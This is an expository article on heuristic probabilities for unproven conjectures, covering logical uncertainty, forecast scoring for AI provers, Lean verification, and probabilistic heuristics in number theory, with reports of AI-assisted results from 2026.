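# Heuristic probabilities for unproven conjectures in AI-driven mathematics

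## What it means to give an unproven statement a probability

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Mathematicians often express their opinions about conjectures as odds. Computer programs that search for proofs, many built on large language models, now rate unproven statements too, and spend their computing time on the ones with high ratings. These odds and ratings come from several sources, including rough arguments about how often prime numbers occur, statistical models trained on earlier proofs, and the confidence a language model reports when asked.

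Giving an unproven statement a probability usually helps someone make a choice. Suppose a prover, human or machine, wants to establish a large theorem and has written down ten candidate lemmas (intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem). A serious attempt at any of them takes a day, and only two days remain, so the prover has to pick two. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that such judgments are a fundamental part of research because solving a problem takes so much time. A mathematician has to guess which statements are likely to be true, which are likely to have easy proofs, and which would have interesting consequences if proved.

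*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes the loop that most discovery programs share: pick a goal, attempt it within a time limit, store the proof or partial results, learn from them, and pick again. Trying every statement is hopeless. If a program starts with ten statements, joins them in pairs with "and", and does the same with the results, it has about a hundred million statements after three rounds, none of them worth having. The paper's criteria for a program that does real research therefore include the ability to sense which statements may be within reach.

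### Logical omniscience

Textbook probability theory is of little use for choosing among ten lemmas. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true while the second is false. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before computing anything. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives the claim probability 0. Likewise, every lemma on the list must have probability 1 if it is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable, and only statements that the axioms leave open can take a value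 in between.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the observation to Good in 1950. The standard defence of the probability rules, that people whose degrees of belief break them will accept a package of bets that loses money however things turn out, leaves this demand in place. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker can arrange such a loss just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor does not. Someone who gives the digit a 10 percent chance of being a 7 would sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has already computed that the digit is a 7 can buy the ticket and be sure of a profit. Yet 10 percent is the sensible probability for anyone who has not done the computation.

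The probability of an unproven statement describes the state of somebody's work, since whether a proof exists is not random. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, separates uncertainty that comes from missing information, such as uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, from uncertainty that comes from limited reasoning. Anyone who has a definition of π already has all the information that determines its digits, but still has to calculate them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the second kind logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

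The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* gives an example where such a probability sensibly changes. An observer receives a network of n points and learns that it contains exactly one largest clique, a group of points all linked to one another, of size n^0.49. The network already determines whether point 17 is in the clique, but finding the clique takes far longer than the observer has. With 10,000 points, the clique has about 91 members, so a reasonable starting probability is a little under 1 percent. The observer can then count point 17's links. If the point has too few to belong to a clique of that size, the probability drops to 0, and if it has somewhat more than average, the probability rises. The observer has worked out more of what the network implies without receiving any new data.

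Here, the truth probability of a statement is how likely it is to be true, given what a reasoner has worked out so far. Theories such as logical induction address whether these probabilities can obey strict rules. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

### Truth, proof and success

MacFie interprets a truth probability, such as 0.7, as encoding the odds at which someone would bet on the statement. But the bet can never be settled if the statement has neither a proof nor a refutation. We therefore need to distinguish the truth probability from the probability that a proof exists and from the success probability, which is how likely a particular prover is to prove or disprove the statement within a stated budget.

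*The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2* discusses a conjecture that amounts to saying that every power of two, beyond a few small cases such as 1,024, contains a digit of 5 or more. The number 2^n has about n/log₂10 decimal digits. If the digits behave like random ones, each has an even chance of falling between 0 and 4, so the chance that all of them do is about (1/2)^(n/log₂10). Once every case up to n = 1,000 has been checked, adding up the chances for all larger n puts the chance of another exception at about 10⁻⁹⁰. This is a heuristic argument, meaning one that makes a mathematical statement likely without proving it, and it is about as strong as such arguments get.

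The same post places the conjecture in a large class of statements that mathematicians have had no idea how to prove. A prover with a week and no new idea therefore has a probability near 0 of proving it, even though the probability that it is true is very near 1. If it were among the ten lemmas, ranking them by probability of truth would put it at the top of the list and waste the day.

Judging whether a proof exists is harder. *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable* (Calude, 2018) summarises Gödel's incompleteness theorem as guaranteeing that any sound theory with finitely specified axioms and enough strength for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Freeman Dyson wanted a simple example, and *A Challenge from Dyson* (2014) quotes his candidate: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For instance, 131,072 is a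 power of two, and its reversal, 270,131, is not a power of five. If Dyson's statement is false, a single counterexample refutes it, and anyone can check the counterexample by arithmetic. So if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the statement, it must be true. This doesn't show that the axioms fail to settle it, though. Dyson believed that they do, but he offered no proof.

John Conway's *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013) describes a rule that sends 2k to 3k, 4k + 1 to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 to 3k − 1. Starting from 8, it produces 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45 and so on. Conway thought that the sequence never returns to 8 and that no proof of this exists. *Amusical Permutations and Unsettleable Problems* (ThatsMaths, 2023) adds that he thought the absence of a proof was itself unprovable. He had little doubt that the claim was true. Hines's *Undecidability in arithmetic* quotes a remark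 that the chance of it being false is far smaller than the share of published proofs that contain fallacies. Conway therefore gave the claim a probability close to 1 of being true and a very low probability of having a proof. The second opinion is much harder to test than the first, since a failed search for a proof never shows that there is none.

A disproof also counts as success, so the probability of success depends less on whether the statement is true than one might expect. A false lemma with a small counterexample may be the easiest of the ten to settle. It could have a 0.02 probability of being true and a 0.95 probability of being settled, and settling it might be worth the day if that stops the prover from building on it.

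The probability that a model will resolve a conjecture also depends on its budget of time and computation, because success within an afternoon and success within a month are different events. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model, pick open conjectures that it gave at least an even chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. The attempts then went on for almost three weeks, with several copies of the model working in parallel. The researchers warn that the outcomes are not fixed-budget success probabilities.

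### What a proof assistant checks

Guessing probabilities does not compromise the correctness of a finished proof, provided that the proof is checked independently. For AI provers, a proof assistant usually does the checking.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written as code by a person or program. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first writes the statement in Lean's language. The author then writes the even numbers a and b as 2m and 2n for some m and n, and shows that a + b equals 2(m + n). A small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Because the kernel makes the decision, the rest of the software can be large and unreliable. Authors usually build on Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and proved theorems, so they can cite a known result instead of proving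 it again.

The prover makes guesses earlier, while it searches for a proof. It may use premise selection, which chooses from a library the few known theorems likely to help, or a value function, which is a learned estimate of how promising an unfinished proof is. These guesses determine what the program tries next. A bad guess can waste time or cause the program to miss a proof it could have found, but it cannot get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel does not use the guesses when it checks a proof.

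This already matters for the most prominent problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to millions of lines of Lean. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that Alpöge's accompanying outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean version was the only reason to take the result seriously.

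The kernel checks a proof only relative to its axioms, and an author can add an axiom or mark a missing step with a placeholder that Lean calls "sorry". Readers can check for both, as Khaitan and colleagues did for the thirteen Lean files in their study. They found no placeholders and only the three axioms that Mathlib uses throughout.

Statement faithfulness, or whether the formal statement matches the informal conjecture, is more troublesome. In one problem Khaitan and colleagues posed, the wording allowed a parameter to equal zero, where the equation imposed no real condition. The model correctly answered the question as written but did not address the intended problem. Gaps in Mathlib cause a related difficulty. It lacks several tools of modern geometry, including a theory of mean-curvature flow, so some of the thirteen files take geometric facts as hypotheses and prove the rest.

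Guided search may make the wording problem worse. A carelessly worded statement is often easier to prove or disprove than the one its author intended, and a prover guided by accurate estimates of its chance of success would then favor the careless version.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

The best possible forecast for a single statement is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. MacFie concludes that uncertainty about unproven statements makes sense only over a set of questions, and the usual ways of grading forecasts also work on sets.

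A prover is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 percent of the lemmas to which it assigns a probability of 70 percent should succeed. The common measures assess different aspects of a forecaster's performance.

The Brier score is the average squared error. With N forecasts, where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

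Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect score is zero, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 gets the best expected score by saying 0.3.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bands and takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each band. It then averages these differences, weighting each band by the number of forecasts in it.

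AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The invented forecasts below show how these measures can differ. A prover estimates its chance of settling each of five lemmas, then settles only one. The last two columns show the same example with 0.5 subtracted from every forecast.

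| Lemma | Forecast | Settled? | Squared error | Forecast minus 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | no | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.7 | no | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.5 | no | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.7 | 1 in 5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

As probabilities the original forecasts are dreadful. They add up to 3.5 expected successes against one actual success, and the Brier score of 0.35 is worse than answering 0.5 throughout. For ECE, take one band from 0.5 up to 0.75 and another from 0.75 to 1. The lower band holds C, D and E, with an average forecast of 0.6 and no successes, a gap of 0.6. The upper band holds A and B, with an average of 0.85 and a success rate of one half, a gap of 0.35. Weighting the gaps by three fifths and two fifths gives an ECE of 0.50. (Bands of width 0.1 would give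 0.54. This dependence on the bands is a known nuisance, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a variant without them.)

The ranking, however, is perfect. Lemma A has a higher forecast than each of the four failures, so AUROC is 1. Had the prover settled B instead of A, B's forecast would have been higher than those of three of the four failures, for an AUROC of 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast lowers the Brier score to 0.10 but doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the general point that any rescaling which preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a forecaster can rank well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A prover that gave every lemma 0.2 would have an ECE of zero here and an AUROC of 0.5, so its forecasts would be calibrated on average but would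 not help in choosing between lemmas.

For the prover with two days left, only the ranking matters. With either set of forecasts in the table, it tries A and B, and it settles A. Calibration matters for deciding whether to spend the two days at all, or how many successes to promise whoever pays for the computers.

Truth probabilities are harder to grade than success probabilities. Every success forecast can be graded when the prover's budget runs out, because the prover has either settled the statement or not. We can't grade a truth forecast until somebody settles the statement, which may take centuries. Even then, the settled statements are a biased sample, because they tend to be the ones that were easier to settle.

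## Heuristic arguments in number theory, checked against the record

Number theory has the best record for grading truth probabilities, because mathematicians have been making numerical predictions about whole numbers for well over a century and later work has settled many of them. Most of the predictions come from treating fixed facts as if they were random. For example, mathematicians pretend that a weighted coin decided whether 1,000,003 is prime, do the same for every other number, and work out what the coins would usually produce. The argument about powers of two with no digit above 4 used this method.

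### Counting twin primes

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the conjecture as its leading example, following an account by the mathematician Terence Tao.

The calculation starts from the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. The theorem is that about one in ln N of the numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln N is 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime. A random x up to N is therefore prime with probability about 1/ln N, and x + 2 is prime with about the same probability.

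Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often both are prime. The heuristic step is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. The two probabilities then multiply:

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ (1/ln N) × (1/ln N) = 1/ln²N.

That gives about N/ln²N pairs up to N, or 5,239 pairs up to a million.

A connection turns up at once. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd as well, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Each small prime p calls for a correction like this. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, p would divide neither of them with probability (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2 that would be a quarter, but 2 really divides neither of them half the time, whenever x is odd, so the estimate doubles. An odd p divides neither with probability 1 − 2/p, since it divides x for one remainder and x + 2 for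 another. The correction factor is

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which comes to 0.75 for p = 3, 0.94 for p = 5 and 0.97 for p = 7, and keeps getting closer to 1. Multiplying these factors over all the odd primes gives the twin prime constant, C₂ = 0.660..., and the corrected estimate is 2C₂N/ln²N, about 32 percent above the original. Hardy and Littlewood published this form in 1923. They also allowed for the fact that primes are denser among smaller numbers, by replacing N/ln²N with the integral of 1/ln²t from 2 to N.

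| Twin prime pairs up to 1,000,000 | Count |
|---|---|
| Independence alone, N/ln²N | 5,239 |
| With the correction for small primes | 6,917 |
| With the correction and a varying density | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The last estimate is off by 79, or 1 percent. If chance decided which pairs were prime, the count would typically differ from its average by about √8,248, or 91, so the error is within the range expected from chance.

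The estimate N/ln²N grows without limit, so the model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues warn against accepting that number uncritically. Assuming only independence gives the same estimate, and the same probability of 1, for prime pairs x and x + 1, yet 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The correction factors would fix this error, since the factor for p = 2 is zero for these pairs. They would also fix the estimate for the triple n, n + 2, n + 4, one of which is always divisible by 3. But they account only for connections that come from divisibility by a fixed prime.

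The paper therefore separates two kinds of doubt, chance and defeasibility. The model predicts one or two pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and chance can explain why there are four. Defeasibility is the paper's term for the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the whole estimate. The probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for defeasibility.

Proven results are still much weaker than what the heuristic predicts. Yitang Zhang showed in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600, and a collaboration called Polymath reduced it to 246, which stood for more than a decade. In August 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) proved a bound of 240. Days later, the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su announced a bound of 186, reached using an internal version of GPT-6 Astra.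 Su said in an interview (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*) that the last step, from 188 to 186, had taken the most work, and that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still a long way off. Even assuming another strong conjecture about how primes are distributed in arithmetic progressions, the method cannot get the bound below 6.

The parity barrier blocks a proof. The standard tools are sieves, which discard numbers with small factors and estimate how many remain. A sieve on its own cannot separate numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. Lewulis (2026) writes in *Clusters of primes revisited* that the information needed to detect only prime pairs is well beyond reach. Anyone trying to prove the conjecture with these tools therefore has a low probability of success, even though the model treats it as certain and predicts the count to within 1 percent.

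### Verdicts from sums

Many conjectures are about whether something ever happens, or whether it happens infinitely often. To predict the answer, one assigns a probability to each possible instance and adds the probabilities. A finite total suggests finitely many instances, and a total well below 1 suggests none. If the total is infinite and the instances look unrelated, one expects infinitely many. For independent random events this is a theorem, the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

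Fermat believed that all numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, now called Fermat numbers, were prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are, but Euler found in 1732 that 641 divides the sixth. A random number near 2^(2^n) has about a 1.44/2^n chance of being prime. This chance halves each time n goes up by one, so the expected number of Fermat primes is finite. Mathematicians have shown that every Fermat number from n = 5 to n = 32 is composite, and the expected number of primes among all later ones is about 3 in 10 billion. However, the factors of a Fermat number must have a special form that rules out small primes, which makes these numbers likelier to be prime than others of their size. Correcting for this multiplies the expected number by several tens, which still leaves it far below one in a million.

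Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An even number N can be split into two parts in about N/2 ways, and both parts are prime with probability about 1/ln²N. For N = 1,000,000, the expected number of splittings into two primes is about 2,600. If the splittings behave independently, the chance that there are none is about e^(−2,600), or less than 1 in 10^1,100. Correcting for small primes strengthens the argument, because it raises the expected number for every even N. The chance of failure falls so fast as N grows that its sum over all even N past a million is still negligible. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, and the expected number of exceptions beyond that point has more than 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Harald Helfgott showed in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes,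 but the parity barrier, a limitation of sieve methods, has so far blocked a proof of the two-prime version.

With Fermat's last theorem the method can be marked against a known answer. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, denies that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. There are about N^(1/n) nth powers up to N, which makes N^(2/n) pairs to add together. A number of size N is an nth power with probability about N^(1/n − 1). The expected number of solutions of size about N is therefore

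N^(2/n) × N^(1/n − 1) = N^(3/n − 1).

For n = 2, the expected count grows with N, and there are infinitely many Pythagorean triples. For n ≥ 4, it shrinks, and its sum over N = 2, 4, 8, ... is finite. For n = 3, the exponent is zero, so the model predicts about the same number of new solutions each time N doubles, and therefore infinitely many in total, but there are none.

The heuristic fails in the cubic case because the equation describes an elliptic curve, on which one can combine known rational points to make new ones. Some cubic equations have infinitely many solutions and others have almost none, so the average that the model predicts fits neither kind. Correcting for small primes does not help, because the relation between solutions is algebraic and does not depend on divisibility by any one prime.

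Tao used the same sort of count in 2012 to explain why mathematicians expected the abc conjecture to be true. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. Their radical is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, which is less than c. Martin and Miao (2014) catalogue such cases in *abc triples*, and there are infinitely many. One family is 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, where the radical is at most three quarters of c because 8 divides 9ⁿ − 1. The conjecture is that the radical is hardly ever *much* smaller than c. More precisely, for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c greater than the radical raised to the power 1 + ε.

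To count the expected exceptions, suppose that c is about N and that the radicals of a, b and c are about N^α, N^β and N^γ. A triple is an exception when α + β + γ is less than 1 by some fixed margin. There are about N^(α+β+γ) ways to choose the three radicals. Tao proved that the number of integers below N with any given radical is smaller than any fixed positive power of N once N is large, so the number of candidate triples is also about N^(α+β+γ). The heuristic assumption is that a and b have no special relation to c, so that a + b equals c with probability about 1/N. The expected number of exceptions of size N is then about N^(α+β+γ−1). This is a negative power of N, so the sum over N = 2, 4, 8 and so on is finite.

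The condition about common factors excludes trivial examples such as 2^k + 2^k = 2^(k+1), where c can be arbitrarily large and the radical is always 2. Tao saw no group structure in a + b = c like the one that makes the heuristic fail for the cubic Fermat equation, though he noted that a less obvious connection could exist.

The status of the abc conjecture is changing as of December 2026. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, but leading mathematicians said it had a gap. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, said that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that the released Lean files held only the statements, with "sorry" in place of every proof, and that Alpöge said the rest would follow soon.

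Christiano and colleagues reviewed a sample of the 105 pages that Wikipedia listed as unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. Random models of the primes justified about 30 percent, and counts like the one for Fermat's equation about 6 percent. They were judging their own arguments, and they admit that they could not measure how often an equally convincing argument can be found for a false statement, which is one reason they want to formalise the method.

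### Coin flips and the Riemann hypothesis

Another random model concerns the parity of the number of prime factors, which sieves cannot detect. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x.

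The Möbius function is nonzero, either 1 or −1, for about 61 percent of positive integers, and nothing obvious favours one sign over the other. If the signs were fair coin flips, M(x), the sum of the function's values up to x, would be the difference between heads and tails in about 0.61x tosses. That difference is typically about the square root of the number of tosses, or 0.78√x. For x = 1,000,000 the typical size would be 780, and the actual value of M(x) is 212.

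The coin-flip model predicts that for any ε > 0, |M(x)| eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε). Littlewood showed in 1912 that this bound, called square-root cancellation, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so for a century the coin-flip argument was one of the standard reasons to believe the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof confirmed the prediction, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished checking the Lean version on 21 November 2026 and found no errors.

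The model also predicts that a conjecture of Franz Mertens is false, although calculation seemed to support it. He proposed in 1897 that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Past x = 200, |M(x)| stays below 0.6√x for more than a hundred trillion values of x. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between heads and tails in k fair coin tosses keeps returning to about √(2k ln ln k), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √k.

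In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture that |M(x)| stays below √x for all x > 1, as the coin-flip heuristic had predicted. They computed 2,000 zeros of the Riemann zeta function to about a hundred digits and found places where the zeros' contributions line up. This showed that M(x) rises above 1.06√x for some x and falls below −1.009√x for others. The proof does not produce an actual x, but later work showed that at least one counterexample lies below e^(1.59 × 10^40).

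The coin-flip model does less well on the exact size of the swings in M(x). Steve Gonek conjectured, using the zeros of the zeta function, that M(x) reaches about √x (ln ln ln x)^(5/4), well below what independent flips would give. The signs are not independent, because μ(2n) = −μ(n) for every odd n, so earlier signs determine many later ones.

### What the random models missed

In the standard model of the primes, which goes back to Harald Cramér in the 1930s, each number n is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of all the others. The model predicts that every interval of length (ln x)³ starting at x contains about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

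Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the predicted count of primes is wrong for some intervals, however large x is, when the interval length is any fixed power of ln x. For each power, infinitely many intervals exceed the predicted count by at least some constant percentage, and infinitely many fall short by at least some constant percentage. The result was very surprising because the intervals are long enough for random variation to average out, which had made the prediction look safe.

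Cramér's model ignores divisibility by small primes. Let P be the product of all the primes up to some bound z. The numbers that none of these primes divide include every prime larger than z, and they repeat in a pattern of length P. Their share over a whole period is fixed, but the pattern after each multiple of P is always the same, and a short stretch of it can contain too few or too many of them. When z is large, for instance, the first z² numbers after a multiple of P contain about 11 percent fewer than that share would give. Over longer stretches the discrepancy is smaller and is sometimes a surplus, but it does not average out, because it recurs after every multiple of P. Maier chose P so that the discrepancy would appear in the primes themselves.

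A better model removes the multiples of small primes before choosing primes at random from the remaining integers. Cramér had predicted that the largest gaps between consecutive primes near x would be about ln²x. Andrew Granville used a model of this kind to raise that prediction by at least 12 percent. Maier's theorem does not undermine the twin prime estimate, which already corrects for small primes.

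The other failure is more worrying, because the researchers had allowed for small primes. An Apollonian circle packing starts with four circles that all touch one another, one enclosing the other three. Each gap is then filled with the largest circle that fits, and this continues without end. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for the outer circle. If the first four curvatures are integers, all the rest are too. Starting from −1, 2, 2 and 3, the next circles have curvatures such as 3, 6 and 15.

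In each packing, the curvatures can leave only certain remainders when divided by 24. The local-global conjecture was that every large enough number with a permitted remainder is a curvature somewhere in the packing. The heuristic case for it was strong. The number of circles with curvature up to N grows like N^1.3057, so a typical permitted number near N should appear about N^0.3057 times, up to a constant factor. For N = 10 billion that is about a thousand times, so the chance that such a number never appears looks tiny. Elena Fuchs and Katherine Sanden published supporting computations in 2011, and Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich later proved that the share of permitted numbers up to N that never appear tends to zero as N grows.

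In 2023 Summer Haag, Clyde Kertzer, James Rickards and Katherine Stange proved the conjecture false for many packings. They had been tabulating which pairs of curvatures could occur in the same packing and found gaps that were unexpected under the conjecture. Their explanation uses quadratic reciprocity, an old theorem about which numbers have the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by a given number. With it, they assign each circle a plus or minus sign and show that touching circles have the same sign. A chain of touching circles connects any two circles in a packing, so every circle in the packing has the same sign. In some packings a minus sign rules out every curvature that is a perfect square, and in others it rules out a family such as twice or three times the squares.

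The missing family escaped notice because squares are rare, with only 100,000 of them up to 10 billion. It fits within the vanishing share of curvatures that Bourgain and Kontorovich's result allows to be missing, and in a table of missing curvatures it looks like the thinning list of exceptions that the conjecture allowed for. The arithmetic that gave each square a thousand expected appearances was correct, but the model treated events as separate when an algebraic law tied them together, as with the cubic Fermat equation. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean by defeasibility, and a tiny computed probability of failure does not protect against it.

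### Checked cases and small numbers

George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) is the best-known account of how mathematicians come to believe things before proving them. His basic pattern is that if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. He also insisted that the more surprising B would have been without A, the more credible A becomes.

In terms of probability, when A implies B,

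P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B).

If a conjecture has a 0.3 probability of being true, confirming a consequence that had a probability of 0.4 raises the conjecture's probability to 0.75, while confirming one that had a probability of 0.98 raises it only to 0.306. Once a conjecture has held in a million cases, it is nearly certain to hold in the next case of the same sort, so checking that case adds almost no support. A new kind of test gives stronger evidence. The twin prime estimate gains much of its credibility from how close the predicted count of 8,248 is to the actual count of 8,169, since a wrong theory would be unlikely to come so close. Continuing to find twin primes would be much weaker evidence. Pólya thought that logic can determine only the direction in which belief should move, and that the strength of the evidence remains partly a personal judgment.

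Pólya had reason to be careful with heuristic arguments. In 1919 he observed that, for every limit he tried, at least half of the numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (The number 1 has no prime factors, so its count is even.) He asked whether this holds for every limit from 2 onward. It first fails at 906,150,257, where numbers with an even count outnumber those with an odd count by one.

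Conjectures cover numbers far larger than anyone can check. The standard example concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral li(x), which estimates π(x) by integrating the density 1/ln t. Up to a million there are 78,498 primes, and li(x) is about 130 larger. It is larger for every x checked so far, up to 10^19. Yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. His student Stanley Skewes showed in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first reversal comes before 10^(10^(10^34)), which became known as Skewes's number. Computations with the zeros of the zeta function have since found a reversal near 1.4 × 10^316.

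A naive random model would put π(x) above li(x) about half the time, so the model needs correcting as well as the extrapolation. A comment on *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* cites a similar case, Chebyshev's bias, as the best example its writer could find of a simple heuristic leading people astray. Primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 are usually slightly ahead of those that leave remainder 1, and they first fall behind at 26,861. The expected even split applies to primes and their powers counted together. The square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the squares take up part of the remainder-1 share. Prime squares also explain why π(x) is usually below li(x), which estimates the number of primes plus half the number of prime squares.

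Rubinstein, who later checked the Lean proof, calculated the size of both effects with Peter Sarnak in 1994. On a logarithmic scale, the remainder-3 primes lead 99.6 percent of the time, and π(x) exceeds li(x) about one four-millionth of the time. Their argument assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, now proved, and an unproved claim that the zeros have no simple arithmetic relations among them.

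How much a long run of checked cases should count therefore depends on where exceptions are likely under the model. For Goldbach's conjecture, the expected exceptions are concentrated among the smallest numbers, so checking up to 4 × 10^18 covers almost all of the risk under the model. For the Mertens conjecture and the comparison of π(x) with li(x), the risk does not fade as x grows. The swings grow roughly as ln ln ln x, relative to √x in the first case and to the usual shortfall of primes in the second. This triple logarithm is 1.33 at 10^19, where the checking of li(x) stops, and only 1.89 near 1.4 × 10^316, where π(x) is known to exceed li(x).

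## Theories of rational belief about undecided mathematics

Kurt Gödel thought that checking cases could bring a mathematician as close to certainty as anyone liked. His example was the claim that for every n, at least one decimal digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. In a passage that MacFie quotes, he wrote that the probability of this claim "converges toward 1 as one goes on verifying it" for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked in reply how anyone would compute such a probability, and for which n it would pass 0.999.

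One answer comes from modelling the digits as random. The chance that all n² − n − 1 digits strictly between the two positions are 0 is then 10^−(n² − n − 1). This is 1 in 100,000 for n = 3 and far smaller for larger n, so checking n = 2 is enough to pass 0.999. But nobody has proved that the digits of π behave like random ones, and models of this kind sometimes fail. Boolos's question therefore leads to the more general question of what rules such probabilities should obey, whatever model they come from.

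I. J. Good noticed in 1950 that the ordinary rules of probability require logical omniscience, and he proposed weaker rules for people who have not worked everything out. Ian Hacking made a similar proposal in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". Under these weaker rules, someone who believes A can doubt B until they have proved that A implies B. *Logical Induction*, which recounts this history, objects that the rules give no guidance before the proof, when a mathematician may strongly suspect that A implies B.

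### Coherence

Haim Gaifman started from the other end in 1964, with the probabilities that someone with unlimited time to think would reach. Such probabilities are coherent, relative to a set of axioms, if they obey three rules:

- Every theorem has probability 1.
- Every statement that the axioms refute has probability 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

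The first two rules amount to logical omniscience. Together, the three rules also make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

No program can compute a coherent set of probabilities for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this by contradiction in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If a program could compute such probabilities, it could also go through a list of all the statements of arithmetic and add each one, or its negation, to a growing collection whose probability as a whole stays above 0. At least one of the two choices always keeps that probability positive, and the program can find it by computing both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one is clearly positive. The collection never contradicts the axioms, because a contradiction has probability 0. The program would therefore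 settle every statement of arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

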